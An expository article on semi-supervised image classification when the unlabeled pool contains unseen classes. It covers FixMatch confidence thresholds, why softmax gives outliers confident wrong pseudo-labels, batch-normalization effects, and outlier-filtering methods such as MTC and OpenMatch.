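# Pseudo-labels and confidence thresholds when unlabeled data contains unseen classes

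## Learning from unlabeled data with a confidence threshold

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a small set of labeled examples and a much larger set of unlabeled ones. It suits tasks where examples are easy to collect but slow to label, such as medical scans that a doctor has to read one by one. In many methods, the model labels the unlabeled examples itself and trains only on the labels to which it gives a high probability. This approach assumes that every unlabeled example belongs to a class for which some labels exist. Real collections often include examples from other classes, and a classifier whose classes are all animals will still label a photograph of a truck as an animal, sometimes with a probability close to one. Researchers have proposed removing such examples, limiting their weight, training on them in some other way, and correcting the probabilities. They disagree about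 how much harm these examples do.

For example, a classifier might sort small photographs into six kinds of animal: bird, cat, deer, dog, frog and horse. A person has labeled 25 photographs of each kind, 150 in all, and about 30,000 more photographs of the same animals have no labels. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) describes the aim as a more accurate classifier than the labeled examples alone would give. The natural comparison is therefore the labeled-only baseline, the same model trained only on the 150 labeled photographs. The unlabeled photographs can help because they show how the images group together. A boundary between cats and dogs is more likely to be right if it runs through the sparse region between two groups than if it cuts through the middle of one.

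For each photograph, the classifier outputs six probabilities that add up to one. The largest is the classifier's confidence. In pseudo-labeling, the class with the largest probability becomes the photograph's training label, called a pseudo-label. With a confidence threshold τ, training uses only pseudo-labels whose confidence is at least τ.

### The FixMatch loss

Much of the later work on unseen classes builds on a method that Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, put together from two older ideas: pseudo-labeling, and the principle that a model should give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image. Each training step uses a batch of B = 64 labeled photographs and μB = 448 unlabeled ones (μ is 7), and adjusts the model to reduce a sum of two terms:

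$$\ell = \ell_s + \lambda_u\,\ell_u$$

$$\ell_s = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} H\big(y_b,\; p(\alpha(x_b))\big)$$

$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B} \mathbb{1}\big(\max q_b \ge \tau\big)\; H\big(\hat{q}_b,\; p(A(u_b))\big)$$

The supervised term ℓ_s is the ordinary training loss on the labeled photographs x_b with their labels y_b. The function p gives the model's class probabilities. H is the cross-entropy, which for a single target class is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that class. It is zero when that probability is one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

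The unlabeled term ℓ_u uses two altered copies of each unlabeled photograph u_b. The light alteration α flips the image half the time and shifts it by up to an eighth of its width or height. The heavy alteration A applies random distortions such as rotation, shearing and color changes, then blanks out a patch. The probabilities for the light copy are q_b, and the pseudo-label q̂_b is the class with the highest probability. The indicator 𝟙 equals one if the confidence is at least τ and zero otherwise. The weight λ_u was 1 and τ was 0.95 in most experiments.

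Suppose one of the unlabeled photographs shows a frog, and the light copy gets a probability of 0.97 for "frog". This passes the threshold, so the indicator is one and "frog" becomes the pseudo-label. The heavy copy, tilted and off-color with a patch missing, gets only 0.60 for "frog". The photograph then adds −ln 0.60, or about 0.51, to the sum, and the training step raises the heavy copy's "frog" probability. If the light copy had scored 0.90, the photograph would have added nothing. It would come up again later in training, after other frog photographs had changed the model, and might pass then.

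Early in training, most photographs fall below the threshold but still count in the denominator μB, so the unlabeled term starts small and grows as confidence rises, without a schedule. Training depends strongly on the contrast between the two copies. When Sohn and colleagues used light copies for both the pseudo-labels and the predictions, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%. When they took the pseudo-labels from heavy copies, training diverged early.

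CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With 25 labels per class and no unseen classes, FixMatch had a test error of 5.07% on it, compared with 39.12% for the baseline trained only on the labeled data.

The threshold helps because a wrong pseudo-label trains the model towards its own mistake, making that mistake more likely and more confident next time. This is called confirmation bias. If every photograph belongs to one of the labeled classes, a correct pseudo-label exists for each, and confident pseudo-labels are correct more often than doubtful ones. A high threshold then discards a larger share of the wrong pseudo-labels than of the correct ones. Sohn and colleagues measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, using 250 labels. Utilization is the share of the unlabeled data used in training.

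| Threshold τ | Utilization at the end of training | Wrong pseudo-labels among those used | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100.00% | 6.39% | 6.40% |
| 0.75 | 99.82% | 5.35% | 5.09% |
| 0.95 | 98.13% | 3.47% | 4.84% |
| 0.99 | 92.14% | 2.06% | 5.05% |

Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.95 cuts the share of wrong labels by almost half and lowers utilization by less than two points. At 0.99 the share of wrong labels falls further, but so does utilization, and the test error is no better. These figures come from a single set of 250 labels, and the differences among the last three rows are no bigger than the variation Sohn and colleagues saw from one set of labels to another. The results support a high threshold, but not 0.95 in particular. Later methods such as FlexMatch and FreeMatch adjust the threshold for each class during training.

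### When the unlabeled data contains other classes

The unlabeled pool could also include 20,000 photographs of airplanes, cars, ships and trucks, with nothing to mark which photographs they are. The six animals are seen classes, meaning each has at least one labeled example. The four kinds of vehicle are unseen classes, which occur in the unlabeled data but have no labeled examples. An unlabeled photograph of an animal is an inlier, and one of a vehicle is an outlier. Open-set semi-supervised learning is the task of learning from a few labeled examples and a mixed pool like this.

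The FixMatch loss has no "none of these" option for outliers. The six animal probabilities still add up to one for a truck, so every pseudo-label for a truck is wrong. Li, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *IOMatch*, give this as the reason outliers lower accuracy. The threshold keeps labels for inliers that are probably right, but it excludes outliers only when the model gives them low confidence. Outliers often get high confidence because training on labeled animals doesn't limit the model's confidence on them. A truck that scores 0.96 for "horse" enters the loss just as the frog did, and the training step raises the "horse" probability for distorted trucks.

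Unlabeled data can easily include classes that the labels don't cover. Oliver and colleagues imagine a developer who wants to recognize ten people, has a few labeled photographs of each, and adds a large pool of unlabeled photographs of random people. Almost all of the photographs in that pool would show someone other than the ten. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2024) describe a milder case in *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning in Open Environments*, where someone collects images from the internet by keyword and gets a wider range of things than the labels cover. Checking the images by hand would fix this, but it would take the labor that semi-supervised learning is meant to save.

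Unlabeled data can differ from labeled data in other ways, such as being in grayscale or including cartoons of the seen classes. Those are separate problems, since a cartoon cat still has a correct label among the seen classes. Open-world semi-supervised learning is also a separate task, in which the model must classify the inliers and sort the outliers into new classes.

### Classifying inliers and detecting outliers

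In *OpenMatch*, Saito, Kim and Saenko (2021) set two goals for open-set learning, which are to classify inliers correctly and to recognize outliers. The first is enough for an animal classifier that will see only animals in use, but one that will also see vehicles must do both. For the second goal, the model usually has an outlier detector, which scores how likely an input is to belong to none of the seen classes.

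Seen-class accuracy, which measures the first goal, is the share of correct answers on test images of the seen classes, excluding outliers. *Geometric Gradient Rectification for Safe Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports 38.33% for the labeled-only baseline and 93.47% for FixMatch on the animal task with vehicles in the pool and 25 labels per class. The baseline looks low, since Sohn and colleagues got about 61% from labels alone with the same number per class and ten classes to choose from. Both figures may be fair, because animals are harder to tell apart than vehicles and Sohn and colleagues trained their baseline on heavily altered images. Even so, Oliver and colleagues found in 2018 that the advantage of semi-supervised methods shrank when the baseline got the same amount of tuning, so large gaps over a labeled-only model deserve some caution.

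The usual measure of detection is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that the detector scores a random outlier as more outlying than a random inlier, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. It does not require a cut-off between the two groups. Models with similar accuracy can differ in AUROC. With 100 labels per class on the animal task, Saito and colleagues found almost the same error on seen classes for FixMatch (29.8%) as for the labeled-only model (30.5%). When they attached the same kind of detector to both, the AUROC was 60.4% for FixMatch and 64.7% for the labeled-only model.

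AUROC ignores whether an inlier ends up in the correct class. Balanced open-set accuracy covers both goals in one number by treating all outliers as one extra class. Kong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Diversify and Conquer*, define it for K seen classes as

$$\mathrm{BA} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=1}^{K+1}\mathrm{Recall}_k$$

where the recall of a class is the share of its test images that the model assigns to it. The averaging matters because outliers can dominate the test set. The CIFAR-10 test set has 4,000 vehicles among its 10,000 images, so a model that called everything an outlier would get 40% on plain accuracy. Its balanced accuracy would be one seventh, or 14%.

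A drawback of the averaging is that all the outliers together make up only one seventh of the score with six seen classes, and 1/51 with 50. A FixMatch classifier that never flagged an outlier, and had the 93.47% seen-class accuracy above, would score 6/7 of that, or about 80%. Under the same conditions, Chen and colleagues report 76.83% for IOMatch and 77.48% for the method of Kong and colleagues, both of which do flag outliers. Balanced accuracy is therefore weak evidence about outlier detection on these tasks unless it is reported with an AUROC or the recall on outliers.

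### The usual test beds

The animal task comes from Oliver and colleagues, who classified the six animal classes of CIFAR-10 with 400 labels per class and varied how many of the classes in the unlabeled data were seen. Saito and colleagues made all four vehicle classes unseen and added two larger datasets, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-30. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 broader groups, and they kept seen and unseen classes in different groups. ImageNet-30 has 30 classes from ImageNet, of which the first 20 in alphabetical order are seen.

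| Dataset | Seen / unseen classes | Labels per seen class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 animals / 4 vehicles | 50, 100 or 400 (Saito and colleagues); 5, 10 or 25 (Kong and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 / 20 and 55 / 45 | 50 or 100 (Saito and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 / 80 and 50 / 50 | 5, 10 or 25 (Kong and colleagues) |
| ImageNet-30 | 20 / 10 | 10% of images (Saito and colleagues); 1% or 5%, which is 13 or 65 images (Kong and colleagues) |

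Researchers were still using the CIFAR-10 split and the later CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-30 splits in 2026, but with far fewer labels than before. A method that did well with 400 labels per class in 2021 may therefore not do well with five. On the 20/80 split, about 80% of the unlabeled images are outliers.

These tests are more favorable than real use in several ways. Animals and vehicles look quite different, and Saito and colleagues acknowledge that outliers resembling inliers are hard to detect. The classes are also equal in size, and *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* (2026) reports that existing open-set methods do poorly when the unlabeled data is imbalanced. Kong and colleagues give each method's best result over all training epochs, which a user could not identify without a large labeled test set.

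The kind of outlier can matter more than whether outliers are present. *C-Score* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared near outliers, which are close in meaning to the seen classes, with far ones. It treated all ten CIFAR-10 classes as seen, gave FixMatch four labels per class, and added as many outliers as inliers to the unlabeled pool. Accuracy averaged 71.3% with a clean pool, 62.5% with images from CIFAR-100 (near), and 70.5% with photographs of house numbers (far). Results varied by four or five points between runs with the clean and house-number pools, so the house numbers made no clear difference to accuracy. However, they made the predictions on the unlabeled pool less evenly spread over the ten classes. An index of this unevenness, where zero means an even spread, rose from 0.14 to 0.55. *C-Score* interprets this as damage that accuracy doesn't show, but the index covers outliers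 as well as inliers, so part of the rise may only mean that most house numbers were assigned to a few classes.

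## How an input of an unseen class gets a confident wrong label

Outliers often pass the confidence threshold because of how a classifier converts scores into probabilities and how neural networks behave on inputs unlike their training data. Once an outlier passes, training on it makes it more likely to pass again.

### How softmax produces high confidence

A neural classifier first gives each seen class a score, called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z_K of the K seen classes into probabilities:

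$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the seen classes are cat, dog and horse, and the unlabeled pool contains a photograph of a fox. The network gives it logits of 6 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "horse". The exponentials are about 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 413.5, so "cat" gets a probability of 403.4/413.5, or about 0.976. This passes a threshold of 0.95, so the fox gets the pseudo-label "cat".

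The probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits. Logits of 1, −3 and −4 would give the same probabilities, so 0.976 doesn't measure how much the fox looks like a cat. It is closer to the probability of "cat" assuming the photograph shows a cat, a dog or a horse. That assumption is true for every inlier but false for the fox, so the high probability means only that the features the network relies on fit a cat much better than they fit a dog or a horse.

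Confidence also depends on the size of the logits. Earlier in training, the same fox might have had logits of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.25, and a confidence of 0.60. Multiplying these logits by four gives 6, 2 and 1, and raises the confidence to 0.976 without any new information about foxes. Ordinary training tends to produce this kind of growth. The loss on a labeled cat keeps falling as the lead of "cat" over the other classes increases, and it reaches zero only in the limit. So a network that already classifies all its labeled photographs correctly can still lower its loss by increasing the leads, and weights that do this for labeled cats will often do it for foxes that resemble them.

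### Confidence far from the training data

A network may confidently label a fox as a cat because the two look alike, but it can also be confident on inputs that look like none of its classes. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for a large family of networks. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative and passes a positive input on unchanged. A network of such units divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The theorem makes the mild assumption that no two classes have the same linear coefficients in any region. Then, for almost every input x, there is a class k whose softmax probability p_k(αx) tends to 1 as the scaling factor α grows without limit. This happens because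 the ray from the origin through x eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows, so the lead of the logit with the highest rate grows without limit. Dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax, a common way to soften confidence, doesn't prevent this because the lead still grows without limit.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, as Hein and colleagues note, because pixel values stay between 0 and 1 and an image therefore cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data. They also trained a network on CIFAR-10 with all its labels and measured its confidence on real images from other sources. They then trained a second network that also received noise images in every batch. For each noise image, they searched nearby for the version with the highest confidence and trained the network to spread its probability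 evenly over the classes on that version.

| Images shown to the CIFAR-10 network | Mean confidence, normal training | Above the cut-off that 95% of CIFAR-10 test images pass | Mean confidence, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 95% | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 71.5% | 0.764 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 78.3% | 0.263 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 66.7% | 0.745 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 81.8% | 0.100 |

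The normally trained network was more confident on noise than on photographs of classrooms. Noise training removed the high confidence on noise and most of it on house numbers, but did not change confidence on CIFAR-100. This suggests that the theorem does not explain confident labels on outliers similar to the seen classes, which probably come from shared features. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the classifier and proves that this prevents confidence in the original classes from becoming arbitrarily high far from the data. The guarantee covers only distant inputs, so it does not apply to the fox.

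### How training reinforces the wrong label

The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit of class k is p_k − y_k, where p_k is the predicted probability of class k, and y_k is 1 for the pseudo-label and 0 for every other class. Suppose the light copy of the fox has passed the threshold as "cat", and the heavily altered copy gets 0.60 for "cat", 0.25 for "dog" and 0.15 for "horse". The slopes are then −0.40, 0.25 and 0.15, so the training step pushes the "cat" logit up and the other two down. Both copies go through the same network, so the light copy and other foxes will usually score a little higher for "cat" next time.

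The same loop affects inliers with a wrong pseudo-label. A frog that the model mistakes for a bird also pushes the model further towards "bird". But the model also trains on labeled frogs in every pass through the data, and these pull frog-like images back towards "frog". There are no labeled foxes to correct the fox's pseudo-label. Labeled cats, dogs and horses can change which wrong class the fox gets, but no labeled example shows that it belongs to none of them. Kong and colleagues apply confirmation bias to outliers in this way, and add that separately trained models often settle on different wrong classes for the same outlier.

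Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) measured how strong the loop can be in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with labeled examples of every class, and used its own probabilities as labels for all the unlabeled images, without a threshold. With 500 labels in total, the validation error was 52.44%. A network trained on the labels alone had a test error of 43.64%, but the comparison is loose because that network also used dropout and more image alteration. They also found that the network's certainty on the images it got wrong rose sharply during training.

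Two changes largely stopped the loop. One was mixup, which trains on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels and so discourages extreme probabilities. The other was to put at least 16 labeled images in every batch of 100. Together they reduced the error with 500 labels from 52.44% to 13.68%. With 4,000 labels, the error fell only from 11.40% to 6.90% because plain pseudo-labeling had done much less damage. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also reports that confirmation bias gets worse with fewer labels, and attributes much of it to wrong pseudo-labels early in training.

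FixMatch also includes labeled images in every training step. These tie the seen classes to correct labels, which probably explains part of its good results when all classes have labels, but they can't do this for foxes, which have no labeled images. The experiments by Arazo and colleagues show that the loop occurs and that it depends on the number of labels. They contained no outliers, so they don't measure how strong the loop is on unseen classes.

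### How many accepted labels are correct

Some inliers and some outliers pass the threshold, and the share of accepted inputs with correct labels can be calculated from four quantities. Let o be the share of outliers in the unlabeled pool, a the share of inliers that pass the threshold, b the share of outliers that pass, and c the share of accepted inliers whose pseudo-label is right.

In a pool of 1,000 photographs with o = 0.4, 600 are inliers and 400 are outliers. If a = 0.9, then 540 inliers pass, and with c = 0.95 the model labels 513 of them correctly. If b = 0.6, then 240 outliers pass, all with wrong labels. Training uses 780 pseudo-labels, of which 513 are correct, or about 66%. Without outliers the figure would have been 95%. In general, the share of correct labels among those accepted is

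$$P = \frac{(1-o)\,a\,c}{(1-o)\,a + o\,b} = \frac{c}{1 + \dfrac{o}{1-o}\cdot\dfrac{b}{a}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the first form by (1 − o)a gives the second, in which the pass rates appear only as the ratio b/a. Raising τ lowers both a and b, so it reduces contamination by outliers only if b falls by a larger proportion than a. It can also raise c a little by discarding doubtful inliers, but this can improve P only by a limited amount. With o = 0.4 and b/a = 2/3, P would be only 0.69 even if the model labeled every accepted inlier correctly.

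| Case (o = 0.4) | a | b | c | Correct share P | Share of the pool in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting threshold | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Higher τ, b falls in proportion to a | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 65% |
| Higher τ, b falls faster than a | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 57% |
| Higher τ, b falls more slowly than a | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 67% |

The numbers in the table are invented, but the second row shows how a higher threshold can lower utilization by 13 points with almost no benefit. The threshold worked well for Sohn and colleagues on data without unseen classes, but with outliers, b/a depends on how the model scores classes it has no labels for.

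In measurements by Hein and colleagues, 71.5% of CIFAR-100 images passed a cut-off that 95% of CIFAR-10 test images passed, so b/a was about 0.75. Their network was trained on far more labels than a semi-supervised one would be, so this ratio is only a rough guide.

A large outlier share o makes the problem much worse. On the CIFAR-100 split with 20 seen and 80 unseen classes, o is about 0.8. With b/a at two thirds and c at 0.95, only about 26% of the accepted labels would be correct. Even with o = 0.4 and the same c, getting 90% correct would require b to be at most a twelfth of a, for example 0.075 against 0.9.

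P weights every accepted label equally, but accepted labels contribute unequally to the loss. An outlier whose heavily augmented copy scores 0.99 for the wrong class adds almost nothing to the training step, while one at 0.30 adds a lot. The effect on accuracy also depends on where the wrong labels fall, so a P of 0.66 doesn't mean that a third of the classifier's answers will be wrong.

### Damage to the seen classes

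Wrong labels can damage the features that a network shares across its classes. For example, a long muzzle is good evidence that an animal is a dog and not a cat. If training repeatedly labels foxes "cat", the network has to treat a long muzzle as compatible with "cat", and it gets somewhat worse at telling dogs from cats. Wang, Qiao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Out-of-Distributed Semantic Pruning for Robust Semi-Supervised Learning* that methods which only filter out individual outliers overlook this kind of damage.

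Wrong labels can also move the boundaries between seen classes, which should run through the sparse regions between groups. A few hundred photographs of moose could fill the gap between deer and horses. If most of them get the label "deer", the boundary shifts towards the horses, and the classifier will label some horses as deer. Outliers that resemble no seen class can also shift boundaries if they all get the same label. In the pool of 1,000 above, the 540 accepted inliers average about 90 for each of six animals. If all 240 accepted vehicles got the label "horse", that class would have about 330 pseudo-labels, and the classifier would tend to choose "horse" for animals that are hard to classify. Han et al. (2022), in *On Pseudo-Labeling for Class-Mismatch Semi-Supervised Learning*, address this imbalance by rebalancing the confident pseudo-labels across classes, which also filters out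 some of the outliers.

Outliers can also affect a network through batch normalization, even if none of them gets a wrong label. Many image networks contain layers that subtract the current batch's mean from each internal value and divide by the batch's standard deviation. During training, these layers also keep running averages of the mean and variance, which they use on test images. Suppose some internal value has mean 0 and variance 1 on inliers, and mean 10 and variance 1 on outliers. In a batch with equal numbers of both, the mean is 5. The variance is the average of the two variances plus a quarter of the squared distance between the means, which is 1 + 25 = 26, so the standard deviation is about 5.1. In a batch of only inliers, values of −1 and +1 would stay about the same. In the mixed batch, they become about −1.18 and −0.78, so the gap between them shrinks from 2 to about 0.4.

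An outlier below the threshold can have this effect too. FixMatch has to run every unlabeled photograph through the network to get its confidence, so rejected photographs also change the mean and variance unless the implementation keeps separate statistics.

### What the experiments on distance and batch normalization found

Zhao, Killamsetty and colleagues (2020) separately tested the effects of boundary shifts and batch normalization in *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning with Out of Distribution Data*, revised in 2022 as *How Out-of-Distribution Data Hurts Semi-Supervised Learning*. They compared outliers far from the decision boundary with outliers close to it, in networks with and without batch normalization. Most of the work used virtual adversarial training (VAT), which trains a model to keep its output steady under the small change to an input that would alter the output most. Some used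 the Π-model, which trains for similar outputs under random changes.

The first experiment used "two moons", an artificial dataset of points in two interlocking crescents, with six labeled points and 2,000 unlabeled inliers. Training on the six labels alone gave 84.4% accuracy. When half of the unlabeled points were far outliers, a network without batch normalization still reached 100%, but one with batch normalization fell to 50%, which is chance for two classes. With outliers near the boundary, accuracy was 83.4% without batch normalization and 82.3% with it, both slightly worse than training on the labels alone.

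The next experiment used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with ten labeled images per digit and outliers making up half of the unlabeled pool. The far outliers were pictures of clothing, and the outliers near the boundary were made by averaging two images of different digits.

| Method on MNIST (test accuracy) | No outliers | Far outliers | Outliers near the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAT with batch normalization | 97.2% | 75.0% | 89.9% |
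| VAT without it | 97.1% | 97.0% | 95.4% |
| Π-model with batch normalization | 95.3% | 84.8% | 86.9% |
| Π-model without it | 95.3% | 95.2% | 91.1% |

Without batch normalization, clothing made almost no difference. With it, clothing lowered VAT's accuracy by 22 points, although this result varied by about six points between runs. Outliers near the boundary lowered accuracy in every case, but a good part of the drop came from batch normalization. VAT lost 7.3 points with batch normalization and 1.7 without it, and the Π-model lost 8.4 with it and 4.2 without it.

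A common precaution is to freeze batch normalization, so that unlabeled images no longer update the running averages. Zhao and colleagues conclude that this reduces the damage from far outliers without removing it, but their 2020 figures are poor evidence. On the two moons dataset, the networks with frozen batch normalization have identical accuracies for far and near outliers, down to the standard deviations, which looks like a copying error. Some of those accuracies also contradict their statement that freezing is worse than leaving batch normalization out. They propose weighting each image in the batch statistics instead. They prove that perfect weights, 1 for inliers and 0 for outliers, would restore the inlier statistics exactly, but setting those weights would require knowing which images are outliers.

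The experiments were also limited by their small networks. Neither VAT nor the Π-model uses confident pseudo-labels, so the MNIST results show how outliers affect consistency training in general. The researchers left out FixMatch because one training run took about 100 hours on their hardware. They also judged distance from the boundary by how the images looked, since they knew of no way to measure it.

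Other work supports parts of this result. *Split Batch Normalization* (2019) had already found that the internal statistics of labeled and unlabeled images can differ significantly, and proposed computing them separately. In the 2026 *C-Score* experiments with FixMatch, only the near outliers clearly lowered accuracy. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern without batch normalization, so the large drops in accuracy from far outliers may depend on how an implementation computes its statistics, while the harm from near outliers seems more general.

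### When an outlier does no harm

Training on a wrong label changes the classifier most around the mislabeled input. If the classifier labels trucks as horses, and no animal looks like a truck, the boundaries between animal classes can stay where they were. This is why the far outliers did no harm in the networks without batch normalization.

An outlier may even help training if it shares useful features with the class it is assigned. A fox labeled "cat" still has fur, whiskers and pointed ears, and training on distorted copies of it can make the network better at recognizing these features when an image is tilted or partly blank. The gain for real cats may outweigh the confusion over muzzles, especially if no seen class has a long muzzle. The effect depends on the seen classes as much as on the outlier. If the only seen classes were cat and horse, calling a fox a cat would do little damage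 to the boundary between them. If dog were also a seen class, the same label could do much more damage.

De Silva et al. (2022), in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, found a related effect in linear classifiers on synthetic data and in medium-sized neural networks on image benchmarks. Adding a small number of samples from another distribution could improve generalization, but adding more beyond a certain point made it worse. When the training procedure knew which samples came from the other distribution and weighted them accordingly, the error fell steadily as their number grew. The study did not involve pseudo-labels, so it suggests a benefit is possible in open-set learning but doesn't show how often it occurs. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration and Exploitation of Unlabeled Data for Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning*, argue that semi-supervised training can benefit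 from outliers as well as inliers.

These possible benefits concern accuracy on the seen classes. If the classifier will also be given foxes in use, training on foxes labeled as cats creates a further problem. It raises the classifier's confidence on foxes, and low confidence is one of the few signs that could have identified them as outliers. This fits the results of Saito and colleagues, who found a lower AUROC for FixMatch than for the labeled-only model.

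## The view that outliers should be detected and left out

The most direct way to avoid wrong pseudo-labels on outliers is to give outliers no pseudo-labels. A confidence threshold postpones doubtful labels. This helps with an inlier, because further training may show its right class, but it doesn't help with a fox when the seen classes are cat, dog and horse, because none of them is right. On this view, training needs a separate outlier test that determines whether an input may get a pseudo-label.

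Saito and colleagues make the same point by noting that pseudo-labeling spreads labels from labeled examples to nearby unlabeled ones, and that an outlier has no labeled neighbors of its own class. *Diverse Teacher-Students for Deep Safe Semi-Supervised Learning under Class Mismatch* (2024) describes detecting and excluding such inputs as the mainstream strategy.

A classifier's confidence can be a very poor outlier test when labels are scarce. Yu, Ikami and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Task Curriculum Framework for Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured this with all ten CIFAR-10 classes seen, 250 labels in total and outliers from other sources. Using confidence as the outlier score gave an AUROC of 50.9% for assorted everyday images and 54.3% for photographs of scenes, barely better than chance. For two kinds of random noise, the AUROC was 32.4% and 45.4%, so the classifier was usually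 more confident on noise than on inliers.

### MTC and its automatic cut-off

Yu and colleagues therefore trained an outlier detector alongside the classifier, in a method that later papers call MTC (multi-task curriculum). Every image has an outlier score between 0 and 1. Labeled images start at 0 because they are known inliers, and all unlabeled images start at 1. In the main experiments, most unlabeled images started with the wrong score, since 44,750 were inliers and 10,000 were outliers. The network trains to predict the scores. From the tenth epoch (training pass) on, the method replaces each unlabeled image's score with the network's prediction after every epoch and trains on the new scores.

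An idealized calculation shows why this can separate outliers from the other unlabeled images. Labeled and unlabeled images count equally in the loss. Cats make up 10% of the labeled images, with a score of 0, and about 8.2% of the unlabeled images, with a score of 1. A network that can't tell labeled cats from unlabeled ones does best by predicting the weighted average for both, which is 0.082/(0.1 + 0.082), or about 0.45. This becomes the unlabeled cats' new score, which falls to 0.20, 0.09 and 0.04 in the next three rounds. Photographs of houses resemble no labeled image, so their score stays at 1. But if the network can't distinguish foxes from cats, the foxes' scores fall along with the cats'.

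For the first 100 epochs, MTC trains only the detector. It then also trains the classifier, with a method called MixMatch, on the labeled images and on the unlabeled images whose outlier score is below a cut-off. To set the cut-off, Yu and colleagues used a method that Nobuyuki Otsu published in 1979 for separating the dark and light parts of an image. As *Fast OTSU Thresholding Using Bisection Method* (2025) sets out, it picks the cut-off t with the largest between-class variance:

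$$\sigma_b^2(t) = \omega_0(t)\,\omega_1(t)\,\big[\mu_0(t)-\mu_1(t)\big]^2$$

ω₀ and ω₁ are the shares of images below and above the cut-off, and μ₀ and μ₁ are the mean scores of the two groups. The formula gives higher values to cut-offs that put the group means far apart, and it has no parameter to tune by hand. But ω₀ω₁ is largest when the groups are equal in size and approaches zero when one of them is tiny. A cut-off that isolates a small group of outliers can therefore get a lower value than one that splits the inliers in half.

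Suppose half of the inliers have a score of 0.1, the other half have 0.4, and all outliers have 0.9. The correct cut-off lies between 0.4 and 0.9.

| Outliers among 1,000 images | σ_b² for a cut between 0.1 and 0.4 | σ_b² for a cut between 0.4 and 0.9 | Effect of Otsu's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.072 | 0.101 | Removes all outliers and keeps all inliers |
| 20 | 0.026 | 0.008 | Removes all outliers and half of the inliers |

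With these scores, the choice flips when outliers make up about 10% of the pool. The two rows differ only in the number of outliers.

The experiments show the same weakness. With 250 labels, Yu and colleagues varied the number of scene photographs in the pool and compared MTC with MixMatch trained on the whole pool.

| Outliers in the pool | Share of the pool | MixMatch accuracy | MTC accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
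| 2,000 | 4% | 88.2% | 84.8% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 83.0% | 86.2% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 76.3% | 86.7% |
| 20,000 | 31% | 70.3% | 85.8% |

MTC's accuracy hardly changes as outliers increase, while MixMatch loses 18 points. With only 2,000 outliers, however, MTC's accuracy is more than three points lower than with no filter. Yu and colleagues attribute this mainly to Otsu's method, which sets the wrong cut-off when inliers greatly outnumber outliers. They suggest setting the share of accepted images by hand, but this requires an estimate of the outlier share.

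With 10,000 outliers drawn from everyday images or scenes, MTC kept over 99% of the inliers, and over 98% of the images it kept were inliers. UASD, a method from 2020 that filters by the classifier's confidence, kept only about two thirds of the inliers when Yu and colleagues applied it to MixMatch. With everyday images as outliers, accuracy was 82.4% with no filter, 83.5% with UASD and 86.4% with MTC. This supports training a detector instead of reusing the confidence score. But most of these outliers looked nothing like the seen classes. In a trial with animals as seen classes and vehicles as outliers, the outliers lowered accuracy by only about three points, and MTC recovered two.

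### OpenMatch's one-vs-all classifiers

Saito and colleagues designed OpenMatch in 2021 to avoid a cut-off that depends on the outlier share. The network has one feature extractor, shared by a softmax classifier over the K seen classes and an outlier detector. The detector consists of K one-vs-all classifiers, one for each seen class. The classifier for class j gives the probability r_j(x) that image x belongs to class j. Unlike the softmax probabilities, r₁ to r_K don't have to add up to one, so they can all be low.

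Labeled images train the detector through the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{ova} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\Big[-\log r_{y_b}(x_b)\;-\;\min_{j\neq y_b}\log\big(1-r_j(x_b)\big)\Big]$$

The first term raises the probability from the correct class's classifier. The second lowers the probability from the hardest negative, which is the wrong class whose classifier gives the image the highest probability. For a labeled dog, suppose the dog classifier gives 0.8, the cat classifier 0.3 and the horse classifier 0.05. The loss is −ln 0.8 − ln 0.7, or about 0.58, and the horse classifier adds nothing. Using only the hardest negative concentrates training on the border between a class and the one most easily confused with it. Averaging over all the wrong classes in a task with 80 classes would mostly train classifiers on images they already reject easily.

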